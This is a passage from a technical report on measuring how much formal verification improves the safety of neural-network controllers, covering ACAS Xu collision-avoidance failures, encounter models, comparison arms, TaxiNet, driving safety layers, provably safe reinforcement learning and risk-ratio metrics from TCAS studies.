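- A drone flying at 140 feet per second began to turn as soon as an intruder flying at 1,113 came into range, but the two still passed about 300 feet apart.
- A drone flying at 114 feet per second was already clear of the path of an intruder coming from behind at 1,100. The system turned it back into the intruder's path.
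- A drone flying at 964 feet per second kept turning right towards an intruder that was changing height relative to it. They ended 498.5 feet apart, a foot and a half inside the limit.
- A drone flying at 111 feet per second met an intruder flying at only 390. A few seconds before the end, the advice switched from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the drone, where the input for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

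For the first case, Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, because the system could then advise a turn earlier. Better advice within the existing range would also have worked. By calculation from the same starting point, a drone that held a strong right turn from the first alert would have stayed about 4,000 feet from the intruder. This failure can therefore fairly be counted against the networks, unlike the VerticalCAS violations that no advice could have prevented.

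The second case is the most worrying because the near miss would not have happened without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce the total number of near mid-air collisions and still cause some new ones, which a comparison of totals would not show.

They also looked for conditions in which the system is safe. They took about 32 minutes to prove that the rounded system meets the requirement when drone speeds are restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The system still failed at drone speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and restricting the intruder to low speeds did not make it safe. Whether the same networks pass therefore depends on the operating domain, so a benchmark's designers should fix the domain before they see any results.

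The word "unsafe" in the paper's title applies to an early prototype. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X uses a table, and researchers are studying neural networks as a way to compress it. Christensen and colleagues note that the full standards for ACAS Xa (the version for airliners) and ACAS Xu cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as HCAS and VCAS. Bak and Tran's result therefore doesn't show that any system in service is unsafe. It also doesn't show whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters, so it isn't enough to blame the compression. And four examples, three of them with a drone close to its minimum speed, don't show how often such failures would happen.

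### Sheikhi and Bak's eight tasks

Earlier closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu examined small groups of encounters. In *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop acas xu properties*, for instance, Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) analysed selected scenarios with two tools. Sheikhi and Bak believed that verification tools in 2023 could not handle the full problem, and they wanted something between that and a few scenarios. They defined eight tasks, T1 to T8. The first three vary one or two features of the encounter and fix the rest, and T8 varies everything.

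They then ran a million random encounters for each task. The results are headed "Collision (%)", but the captions describe them as collisions per million simulations. The heading must be right, because the entry for T1 is 0.2333, and a million simulations can't produce a fraction of a collision. Read as a percentage, it gives exactly 2,333 collisions. The entry for T8, 0.0008, gives 8, which is close to the rate of about 11 per million that Bak and Tran found when they sampled encounters in a similar way. One entry in a second set of results, 0.00009, gives a fraction of a collision under either reading and may be a misprint.

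The table gives the results as counts. "Collision" here again means a near mid-air collision, and the intruder flies straight.

| Task | What varies | Collisions per million, same height | Collisions per million, different heights at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Intruder's starting position | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | Both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | Intruder's heading | 2,258 | 0 |
| T4 | Position and heading | 687 | 3 |
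| T5 | Position and intruder's speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | Both speeds and heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | Position and both speeds | 4 | 0 |
| T8 | Position, heading and both speeds | 8 | 0 |

As more features vary, the tasks become harder for a verification tool, but collisions become rarer because the early tasks fix features at dangerous values. In T1, the drone flies at about 111 feet per second and the intruder at 1,019, speeds similar to those in the failures that Bak and Tran found. The drop from 2,333 to 8 therefore does not mean that the system copes better with varied traffic.

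The zeros in the last column are also misleading. Bak and Tran's third failure, with the drone at 964 feet per second, is the kind of encounter T8 covers, so the requirement is false there too. Their random simulations with different heights averaged only 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs, or about one in 21 million, so a million runs would usually find none.

As in ARCH-COMP, the faulty networks stay unrepaired. To measure verification's impact, organisers would have to run the same encounters again on repaired networks.

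### Why the mix of encounters matters

In T8, every position, heading and speed in the operating domain is equally likely, which is not true of real traffic. The simulated aircraft start more than ten nautical miles apart and fly in random directions, so only about one pair in 400 would pass within 500 feet of each other if neither turned. Most of the million encounters therefore need no action.

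The failures are concentrated in a small part of the domain. Bak and Tran ran 150 million uniformly sampled encounters at the same height, and every collision involved an intruder flying at about 928 feet per second (550 knots) or faster. Under uniform sampling, 23% of intruders fly that fast. If only one intruder in a thousand did so in the drone's airspace, and nothing else changed, the simulation would overstate the rate of these collisions by a factor of more than 200.

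Uniform sampling can also make a system look too safe. Julian and colleagues tested a similar set of 45 networks in simulations that included sensor noise, and near mid-air collisions occurred in about 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters. That is roughly 13 times the rate in Bak and Tran's uniform sample. The aircraft in the two studies behaved differently. Julian and colleagues' sample also contained far more situations that called for a decision, since the systems gave an alert in more than half of the encounters.

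An encounter model is a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they are near each other. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers built the models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers searched the tracks for encounters, extracted features such as height, speed and rate of turn, and fitted two linked probability models, one for how an encounter begins and one for how it changes from one second to the next. A simulator creates a new encounter by drawing a starting situation from the first model and extending it step by step with the other.

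This preserves relationships that uniform sampling destroys. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a very slow drone and a very fast intruder will rarely be at the same height. There are two types of model. When air traffic controllers are in contact with both aircraft, their instructions affect both paths, so a correlated model generates the paths together. For aircraft that fly by sight without controllers' help, an uncorrelated model generates each path separately.

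Recorded traffic cannot include aircraft that don't fly yet, and Katz and colleagues say that modellers have to rely on expert judgement for these new types. Traffic also changes, so the models need updating, and newer sources of data help with this. One such source is the OpenSky Network, which collects the position signals that aircraft broadcast. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) describes a way to process the network's large volume of tracks.

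Even a perfect encounter model gives only the probability of a near mid-air collision once an encounter has begun. The operational rate also depends on how often encounters occur:

near mid-air collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter.

A drone over open sea and a drone near a busy airport could face the same risk per encounter but very different overall risks, because the drone near the airport meets other aircraft more often. Benchmark designers therefore need to publish both the encounter rate and the risk per encounter, together with their definition of an encounter. If they count every pair of aircraft within ten miles, encounters will be common and mostly harmless, while a narrower definition makes them rarer and more dangerous.

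### Delay, sensor noise, intruder manoeuvres and held-out scenarios

The time between an advisory and the turn can determine whether an encounter ends safely. The rules in TCAS assume a pilot takes five seconds to respond, and the designers of ACAS X used a random delay. Bak and Tran assume no delay, while Sheikhi and Bak suggest a variant with a delay of up to a quarter of a second. An intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second covers 275 feet in a quarter of a second and 5,500 feet in five seconds. A quarter-second delay could suit a drone that turns automatically, but not one that waits for a remote pilot.

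Sensor noise affects how ACAS Xu chooses its advice, as well as the accuracy of its inputs. The system considers several possible positions for the intruder aircraft, weights them by probability, and picks the advisory with the best average score. Julian and colleagues also apply a penalty outside the networks to stop alerts from ending too early. After they added this penalty and changed the training, near mid-air collisions fell from 1,846 to 1,451 in ten million encounters. A benchmark that gives the networks one exact position and leaves out the surrounding software therefore tests only part of the system.

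The intruder's behaviour has an even larger effect. When Sheikhi and Bak let the intruder in T8 turn steadily instead of flying straight, collisions rose from 8 per million to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn. If the intruder is faster than the drone and always turns towards it, no controller can guarantee safety. Allowing every manoeuvre therefore makes the benchmark's safety requirement impossible to meet, but the task is too easy if the intruder can't manoeuvre at all. Designers can limit the intruder's turns for the proofs and use recorded behaviour for the simulations.

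The team also needs to decide whether to assume that the intruder has a collision-avoidance system. For TCAS, Katz and colleagues cite estimates that the risk falls by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and by about 62 when both have it and follow its advice. A team could improve its result almost eightfold by assuming that the intruder also has TCAS and follows it, without changing its controller.

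A safety proof has to start from situations in which a collision can still be avoided. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, which also covers vertical collision avoidance, uses a region of such situations. According to the paper, earlier closed-loop tools are too imprecise to handle this region, because they either leave out part of it or allow actions that lead out of it.

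Finally, some of the scenarios should remain secret. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between testing the system in simulation and adjusting it. This is sensible, but after many rounds the system may suit the test encounters better than it suits real traffic. Benchmark organisers can reduce this risk by reserving a set of encounters for a single final test. These should come from different months or regions than the public ones, because new samples from the same encounter model would share its mistakes. A proof that covers every encounter in the domain can't be tuned to a sample, although developers might still choose the domain to suit their controller.

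### Simple models and realistic ones

The main argument for a simple model is that verification tools can handle it. Although HCAS has fixed speeds and smaller networks than ACAS Xu, an earlier method needed 227 processor-hours to prove it safe. Bak and Tran used the same fixed speeds with the larger ACAS Xu networks, and their method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. When verification runs this quickly, developers can repeat it after every change to a controller.

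Failures in a simple model are also easier to explain. Earlier simulations with noisy sensors had produced near mid-air collisions, but Bak and Tran note that either the noise or the system could have caused them. In their own encounters, the sensors were perfect and the drone turned exactly as advised, so the system must have caused the failures.

A success in a simple model is weaker evidence. Making the intruder turn steadily is only a small step towards realism, but it raised the collision rate in T8 by a factor of at least 50. Experience with ACAS Xa suggests that even detailed simulators miss problems. Its developers flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to correct their simulation tools, and found several performance problems. Pilots later flew with the system across the United States for nine months. According to Katz and colleagues, that evaluation showed that the traffic alerts and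 the software for tracking other aircraft still needed changes.

A benchmark that used only a realistic model, however, would exclude most verification tools, so it could not measure their effect on safety. It would be better to use both a simple model and a realistic one. Developers would prove what they can in the simple model, where the intruder flies straight or makes limited turns. The organisers would then test every controller, verified or not, on held-out encounters drawn from recorded traffic, with noise and delay. If the proofs made no difference to the number of near mid-air collisions in the realistic test, the simple model would have left out something important.

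## Comparing a system with and without verification

The apparent effect of verification depends on which unverified system is used for comparison. If it is an earlier version of the verified system, the difference between them includes the effects of everything the developers changed in between, even changes unrelated to verification.

### Four arms

To measure the effect of verification, organisers can start with one system and have developers make three others from it. Researchers call the versions they compare in an experiment its arms. The table illustrates this with invented accident rates for the car that follows another.

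| Arm | What the developers do | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing more | 20 |
| Tested | Spend a fixed budget on finding failures by testing, and fix them | 10 |
| Verified and repaired | Spend the same budget on verification, and fix the failures it finds | 8 |
| Monitored | Add a verified run-time monitor to the original car | 6 |

Verification reduced accidents to 8 per million hours, a fifth fewer than the 10 expected with testing alone. A simple before-and-after study would compare the repaired car with the original, which had 20 accidents per million hours, and attribute the whole 60% reduction to verification, even though testing alone would have cut accidents by half.

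The monitor cuts accidents from 20 to 6 in a car that nobody has improved. It might do much less for a car that has already been thoroughly tested and repaired, because repair and monitoring may prevent the same accidents. Organisers can find out by adding the monitor to the tested car as well. They can also give the original car a monitor with the same safe action but no proof, then compare the two monitors to isolate the effect of the proof. Comparing the monitored car with the original would also include the effect of having any safe action to fall back on.

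The testing and verification teams need the same written requirement and equal amounts of engineers' time, computing time and training data. The testing team must not see the failures that the verification team finds, because fixing them would give the testing team's system part of the benefit of verification. Even with the same requirement, the teams may work on different problems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* reports inconsistencies between the written specification of a highway-driving case study and the simulator supplied with it. A team that tested in that simulator would have been solving a slightly different problem from a team that verified against that specification.

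### Smaller networks, slower cars and narrower domains

A confounder is a difference between the systems being compared, other than verification, that also affects the result. Verification often introduces confounders because developers simplify a system until a verification tool can handle it.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks that steer a small racing car through hallways. The car can reach 40 miles per hour, but the researchers fixed the throttle at about 5 miles per hour to keep the verification manageable. Its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, takes 1,081 readings per scan, but the verification tool could handle only about 40, and most of the controllers used 21. Driving slowly probably makes a crash less likely, while using so few readings may make one more likely. If this car crashed less often than a fast one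 with full LiDAR, it would therefore be impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to verification.

One remedy is to give the unverified car the same speed limit, the same number of readings and a network of the same size. This isolates the effect of verification on a given design, but it hides some of the drawbacks of verification, because a team that didn't need a proof could have chosen a better network. A benchmark can therefore include a second comparison in which each team builds the best system it can. If verification helps in the first comparison but not in the second, the restrictions needed for the proof cancel out its benefit.

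The operating domain causes a similar problem. The highway proof in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* covers a single lane with cars ahead or behind. A car that stayed in its lane to remain within the proof would avoid lane-change accidents, and a verified car that drove only in dry weather would avoid accidents caused by rain. The systems with and without verification should therefore face the same trips. If the verified car refuses part of a trip and a person takes over, the benchmark should include any accident the person has.

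### Repair, monitoring and decisions about release

Proving that a controller is safe does not change how it drives. If a tool proves the original car safe at the first attempt, nothing needs repair, so the arms with and without verification contain the same car and have the same accident rate. The proof can still reduce harm if it affects which cars the company sells.

Suppose a company has ten controllers. Eight would cause 1 accident per million hours and two would cause 50, but the company's tests don't reveal the difference. If the company put all ten on the road in equal numbers, the average would be 10.8 accidents per million hours. If verification led it to hold back the two bad ones, the average would fall to 1, although none of the controllers had changed.

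To measure this benefit, organisers would need a large set of controllers, because it doesn't show up when each arm has only one. They would apply two release rules, one based on tests and one on verification, and compare the accident rates of the controllers that each rule approves. They would also have to count the good controllers that each rule rejects, because verification tools often fail to prove that safe systems are safe. Rejecting a good controller can increase harm if people drive themselves instead and have more accidents.

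The benefits of repair and monitoring are easier to measure because they change how the system behaves. But the published experiments on runway taxiing, driving plans, provably safe reinforcement learning and racing cars each leave out at least one of the four arms of the comparison.

### TaxiNet before and after retraining

TaxiNet is an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A hand-written controller then uses these estimates to steer.

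In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to look for failures in the taxiing system, and retrained its neural network. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In most tests it started up to 8 metres away, so the researchers gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. They varied the starting position, time of day, clouds and rain, and simulated about 4,000 runs for each network.

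| Network | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly sampled | The same conditions, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra images from the parts of the runway with most failures | 86% | 0.5% |

The original network did badly in the early morning and where another runway crosses. On clear afternoons its performance was erratic. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and the problem disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator. They also repeated failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft then always met the requirement. This showed that the network, not the controller, had caused the failures. A benchmark could include a version that uses the true position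 as an extra arm, to show the most that repairing the network could achieve.

Most of the improvement did not require knowing why the original network had failed. For the generic network, the researchers kept the same training set size and training settings, but drew new images from the test conditions. This alone raised the success rate from 55% to 82%. The researchers used the failure analysis only for the specialised network. It did 3 percentage points better than the evenly sampled one, but worse on the parts of the runway that were underrepresented in its training set. The difference between 0.6% and 0.5% of runs leaving the runway is about four runs in 4,000, which could easily be chance.

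Fremont and colleagues also continued training the generic network with 20% more images. Its success rate rose from 82% to 85% with ordinary images, stayed at 82% with images of the conditions in which a search had found failures, and fell to 73% with images of the runway crossing alone. If they had tried only the failure-focused images, they would not have known that ordinary ones worked better.

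The study uses a precise requirement to guide a search through simulations. It does not formally prove any property of TaxiNet, although its title includes the words "formal analysis". It therefore has an original arm and a tested arm, but no arm with verification or a monitor, and it cannot show whether a proof would have revealed failures that the simulations missed. The retrained networks' training images came from the same conditions as the tests, so retraining might help less on another runway.

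Later work on TaxiNet concerns monitors. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse the controller and the aircraft's motion without the network, and compute the weakest condition on the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. This condition allows harmless mistakes. In an example from *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a presentation by Păsăreanu, the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to one side and turned by more than about 12 degrees. The network may wrongly place it near the centreline or wrongly judge it to be nearly straight, but not both at once.

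A monitor can check this condition during taxiing and stop the aircraft when the network violates it. Because the monitor has only the network's estimates, it has to be stricter than one that has the true position, so it stops the aircraft more often. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate how likely the network is to trigger the monitor.

The presentation compares TaxiNet with and without another kind of monitor, using the same controller and aircraft model. This monitor uses rules learned from the network's internal activity to reject images that the network is likely to misjudge. After a set number of rejections, it can hand control to the pilot. It accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images and rejected the other 18%. Păsăreanu reports that it improved safety in a probabilistic model of the system. The comparison isolates the effect of this monitor well, but it provides little evidence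 about verified monitors because the learned rules have not been proved correct. A measure of harm would also have to include what happens after each handover. Otherwise, a monitor that rejected every image would count as perfectly safe, because the network could never steer the aircraft off the runway.

### A safety layer for driving plans

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a safety layer that verifies a car's plans while it drives. Whenever the planning software proposes a path, the layer works out every position that other road users could reach without breaking traffic rules. It checks that the first part of the path avoids these positions, then looks for a fail-safe path from the end of that part to a stop in a safe place. If both steps succeed in time, the car starts on the new plan. Otherwise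 it continues with the last approved plan, which already ends in a safe stop.

The researchers applied the layer to traffic situations recorded around Munich. In one, the car turns left across the paths of an oncoming vehicle and a cyclist. In another, a pedestrian looking at his phone steps into the road. They tested three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic, and the car avoided a collision whichever planner it used. In the pedestrian scenario, the planner that ignored traffic had a slightly higher average speed than one that predicted how others would move (6.36 against 6.09 metres per second). At the intersection, the planner that ignored traffic drove more aggressively, which made the layer brake hard, at up to 6 metres per second squared.

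The safety layer is on in every run that compares the planners, so there are no runs without it for comparison. The planner that ignored traffic clearly needed the layer, but no company would sell a car with such a planner. It is less clear how much the layer helped the ordinary planners. For three planning cycles in a row, their plans would have led to a collision with the pedestrian, and the layer slowed the car. From the fifth cycle, 2.4 seconds into the scenario, they reacted to the pedestrian without its help. Running the same scenario with the layer off would have shown whether they reacted soon enough to avoid a collision on their own.

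The guarantee also covers only some accidents. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, explains that no car can rule out every collision, because another driver can always run into it. The layer is designed for legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. But a car that brakes sharply more often might be hit from behind more often, and the law would usually blame the driver behind. A benchmark should therefore count all collisions, whoever is at fault. It also needs simulated drivers who react to the car, because recorded drivers follow the same path whatever the car does.

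*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports more tests of the layer, including 127 on a fenced track, where it kept a test car safe even when the planner randomly ignored obstacles. To examine how often the layer would intervene in commuter traffic, Pek recorded a person driving and applied the layer to the recording afterwards. Of four drives, he analysed the one with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes. The layer made 6,157 checks and could not approve the driver's course in 101 of them.

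Pek judged 47 of these interventions justified and 54 to be false alarms. In 26 of the justified cases the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the data about the surroundings were too uncertain, and 3 came from one incident with a pedestrian. Most of the false alarms (33) occurred because the layer did not yet include right-of-way rules. The longest intervention, also a false alarm, would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 metres per second in 1.75 seconds.

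"Justified" here means that the layer could not guarantee safety, not that a crash would have followed. The driver got through these situations without the layer, in the pedestrian's case by moving partly into the oncoming lane. The study therefore measures how often the layer would intervene, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

In another of Pek's studies, 31 people in a driving simulator steered a car with adaptive cruise control through five dangerous motorway situations, once with the layer and once without. They rated the car with the layer significantly higher for feeling safe in four situations and for comfort in three. However, the car with the layer also received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary cruise control did not take into account, so some of the difference may have come from better information. The ratings also describe how safe people felt,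 which can differ from how often they would crash.

### Provably safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller normally tries unsafe actions many times before it learns to avoid them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of preventing this during both training and use. All three rely on a check that approves an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves another safe action available. The check requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the real system.

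Suppose that the controller of a following car wants to accelerate, but the check approves only braking at 2 metres per second squared or harder. The three methods would respond as follows:

- Action replacement substitutes another approved action, either at random or from a fail-safe controller, which might brake fully.
- Action projection picks the approved action closest to the controller's choice, so the car brakes at exactly 2.
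- Action masking gives the controller only approved actions to choose from, so it could not have chosen to accelerate.

The researchers tried these methods with five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a small drone. All the methods kept the systems safe. Replacement performed best on average, and penalising the controller each time the check intervened improved performance further.

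Since all three methods were safe, ranking them helps an engineer choose between them but does not measure how much harm they prevent. Krasowski and colleagues leave out methods that only verify a controller after training, so their comparison does not include verification followed by repair. It also cannot show whether a controller improved by testing would have been nearly as safe.

The comparison group without the check would need a controller that was also trained without it. A controller trained with masking never has to learn which actions are dangerous. If researchers switched the check off only after training, the controller might fail far more often than one trained without the check, making the check seem to prevent more accidents than it does.

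### Verified and unverified racing cars

The racing-car study provides rare data on real crashes by controllers with and without a proof. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 controllers that used 21 LiDAR readings, six with DDPG and six with TD3, both reinforcement-learning algorithms. The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to turn a corner. The verification tool proved this for seven controllers. For the other five, the tool ran out of time or crashed, which left them without a proof but did not show that they were unsafe.

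Each controller then drove a real car ten times in a hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with the surfaces uncovered. Reflections matter because a reflected laser beam can make a wall seem to be missing. Combining the published results for each controller gives these totals:

| Training algorithm | Proof | Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
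|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | No | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | No | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Both | Yes | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Both | No | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Ivanov and colleagues found that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. The verified controllers avoided a crash in 91% of their runs, but the unverified ones did so in 90%. A proof was a good sign that a controller would work in this hallway, but controllers without one were not likely to fail.

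With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers did better, at 67% against 58%, but the difference comes from the training algorithm rather than the proofs. TD3 controllers were much safer in this hallway, and five of the seven verified controllers used TD3. Among TD3 controllers, those with and without a proof did equally well. Among DDPG controllers, the verified ones did much worse, crashing in 18 of 20 runs.

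Six DDPG controllers are too few to conclude that verification makes controllers worse, because results varied greatly even between controllers trained in the same way. Three DDPG controllers with networks of the same size completed 0, 2 and 8 of their ten runs without a crash when the surfaces were uncovered. If a benchmark trained only one controller per arm, either arm could look better by chance, so each arm needs many controllers.

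Verification would have been a poor way to decide which controllers to release here. It would have approved two controllers that nearly always crashed in the uncovered hallway and rejected three that completed at least eight of ten runs there. Ten test drives per controller were enough to identify the two bad ones. The proofs were correct for the model, which left out reflections.

The study did not test a controller that developers had repaired after verification, or one with a monitor. The researchers reproduced the LiDAR faults in simulation by removing five readings near the corner, and tested four controllers this way. The two DDPG controllers were safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs and the two TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%, which is similar to their order in the real hallway. But when the researchers tried to train a controller that could cope with these faults, neither algorithm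 produced one.

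## Metrics that express safety benefit

The choice of metric can change which controller looks safer, and some common metrics do not measure safety. The table lists five metrics that a benchmark could report.

| Metric | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of properties proved | Properties proved ÷ properties attempted | How much each property matters |
| Share of the operating domain covered | Situations with a proof ÷ all situations, either by volume or weighted by how often each occurs | How dangerous the remaining situations are |
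| Violation rate | Violations ÷ hours, trips or encounters | How bad each violation is, and how much useful work the system did |
| Severity-weighted harm | Frequency × severity, added up over all outcomes | The judgements behind the weights |
| Risk ratio | Probability of harm with a safety measure ÷ probability without it | How large the risk was to begin with, and any new harm from the measure |

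### Properties, coverage, violations and severity

Developers can raise the share of properties proved without making the system safer. Suppose a tool proves 19 of a cruise controller's 20 properties, or 95%, and the unproved one concerns sudden braking ahead. If the developers split one of the proved properties into 81 narrower ones, the tool proves 99 out of 100, but the car responds to sudden braking no better than before.

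Coverage depends on how the benchmark weights each situation. Suppose the operating domain has ten regions of equal size and a verification tool proves a car's controller safe in nine of them. Coverage by volume is 90%. If the tenth region is dense traffic, where the car spends 60% of its time, coverage weighted by exposure is 40%. Weighting by exposure can also misstate the safety benefit, since a proof for dense traffic alone would cover 60% of driving time but prevent few deaths if most fatal crashes happen at high speed on emptier roads.

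Developers can also raise coverage by shrinking the domain. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the system passes. Researchers used it to find the light levels and sun angles at which an automated landing system is safe. The procedure relies on a perception contract, which limits how far the camera system's estimates may differ from the true values in each situation. A tool proves that the aircraft lands safely if the contract holds, and the developers use collected data to check that it does. This is a sensible way to decide when an aircraft may land itself, but coverage of the narrowed domain is always 100%, so a benchmark should calculate coverage over the original domain.

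A violation rate is closer to a measure of harm, but it counts all violations equally. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the aircraft passed 498.5 feet apart, which counts as one near mid-air collision, the same as a direct hit. If they had passed two feet further apart, the encounter would not have counted.

Severity weights address this problem:

harm = Σ (frequency of outcome × severity of outcome)

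When a safety score combines crashes of different severity, the weight given to each level can change which car looks safer. Suppose that, over the same distance, car A has 10 scrapes and 2 fatal crashes, and car B has 50 scrapes and 1 fatal crash. If a fatal crash counts as much as 100 scrapes, A scores 210 and B scores 150, so B looks safer. If it counts as much as 20 scrapes, A scores 50 and B scores 70, so A looks safer. Publishing the count for each level of severity lets readers apply their own weights.

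### Risk ratio and the effect of verification

A risk ratio below 1 means a safety measure reduces harm, above 1 that it increases harm, and exactly 1 that it makes no difference. The table gives a hypothetical example in which each system faces the same million encounters between aircraft.

| System | Collisions | Risk ratio compared with no system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 |
| Unverified controller | 100 | 0.10 |
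| Verified controller | 40 | 0.04 |

The verified controller prevents 960 (96%) of the 1,000 collisions that occur without a controller, but the unverified one already prevents 900, so most of the benefit comes from having a controller at all. The effect of verification is the ratio of collisions with the verified controller to collisions with the unverified one, 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4, which means 60% fewer collisions.

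A benchmark should report both the ratio of collision rates with and without verification and the difference between them. If verification reduces collisions from 100 to 40 per million encounters, the ratio is 0.4 and the difference is 60 per million. A reduction from 10 to 4 per million has the same ratio, but the difference is only 6 per million.

The 40 remaining collisions may include some that the controller caused. An unresolved collision happens both with and without the system, while an induced collision happens only with it. To separate them, researchers simulate every encounter twice, once with the system and once without. The two parts add up to the risk ratio:

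risk ratio = (unresolved collisions + induced collisions) ÷ collisions without the system

Suppose the unverified controller has 95 unresolved collisions and 5 induced ones, and the verified controller has 20 of each. The total falls from 100 to 40, but induced collisions, which occur in encounters that would have ended safely without any system, quadruple. Regulators and passengers might reasonably object to that increase.

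### Risk ratios in aviation

Aviation researchers have used risk ratios to evaluate TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) compared two versions of the TCAS software for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The researchers simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a model of US air traffic and counted near mid-air collisions. An earlier study used a European model.

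| Encounter | Version 7.0, US model | Version 7.1, US model | Version 7.0, European model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots follow it | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS but one pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% |

When both pilots follow version 7.1's advice, unresolved collisions contribute 1.28 percentage points of the 1.59% and induced collisions contribute 0.31. When one pilot ignores the advice, these figures rise to 5.34 and 4.27. Induced collisions become about 14 times as common, so a study that assumes both pilots comply would miss most of them.

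One cause was a weakness in how version 7.0 reversed its advice, for example from "climb" to "descend", when an encounter got worse. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS failed to reverse its first instruction. Espindle and colleagues note that a reversal might have prompted the pilots to avoid the accident. Version 7.1 improved how TCAS reverses its advice.

The US and European figures show why a risk ratio needs a baseline. TCAS has lower risk ratios in the US model than in the European one, partly because more of the aircraft fly level, which makes their paths easier to predict. But the risk is still higher in the US, because encounters are about seven times as frequent there, at one every 61 flight hours and one every 432 in Europe. When both pilots follow version 7.0, multiplying the encounter rate, the risk without TCAS and the risk ratio gives about 8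 near mid-air collisions per 10 million flight hours in the US and 1.3 in Europe. This assumes the two models define an encounter in much the same way.

The encounter rate also determines how much the hypothetical verified controller improves safety. Compared with the unverified controller, it would prevent about one collision per million flight hours at the US rate and about one per seven million at the European rate.

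A new version can prevent some collisions and cause others, so Espindle and colleagues also counted the encounters in which only one of the two versions failed. When one pilot ignores the advice, upgrading to version 7.1 would prevent 187 near mid-air collisions per billion flight hours. The study's table shows that the upgrade would cause 6.3 new ones per billion flight hours, but its text implies about 50. The higher figure fits the study's totals, which fall by 140, from 5,000 to 4,860. A benchmark could use the same method to compare a verified controller with an unverified one, because a net reduction of 60 collisions could mean 60 prevented and none caused, or 80 prevented and 20 caused.

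Regulators also use such comparisons for ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS on airliners. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, bases its performance requirements for collision-avoidance software on what TCAS 7.1 achieves. According to ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020), ACAS Xa performs better than TCAS 7.1 in every category the requirements cover and would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%, a risk ratio of roughly 0.8.

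EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, tested ACAS Xa on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) puts the extra safety benefit of ACAS Xa over TCAS 7.1 at 16% to 24% when pilots follow the advice, and at about 47% when one pilot does not. The researchers also looked for cases where ACAS Xa did worse, and found one between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The disadvantage there was at most about a tenth of the overall benefit, and an overall risk ratio would not have shown it.

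### Why component accuracy can mislead

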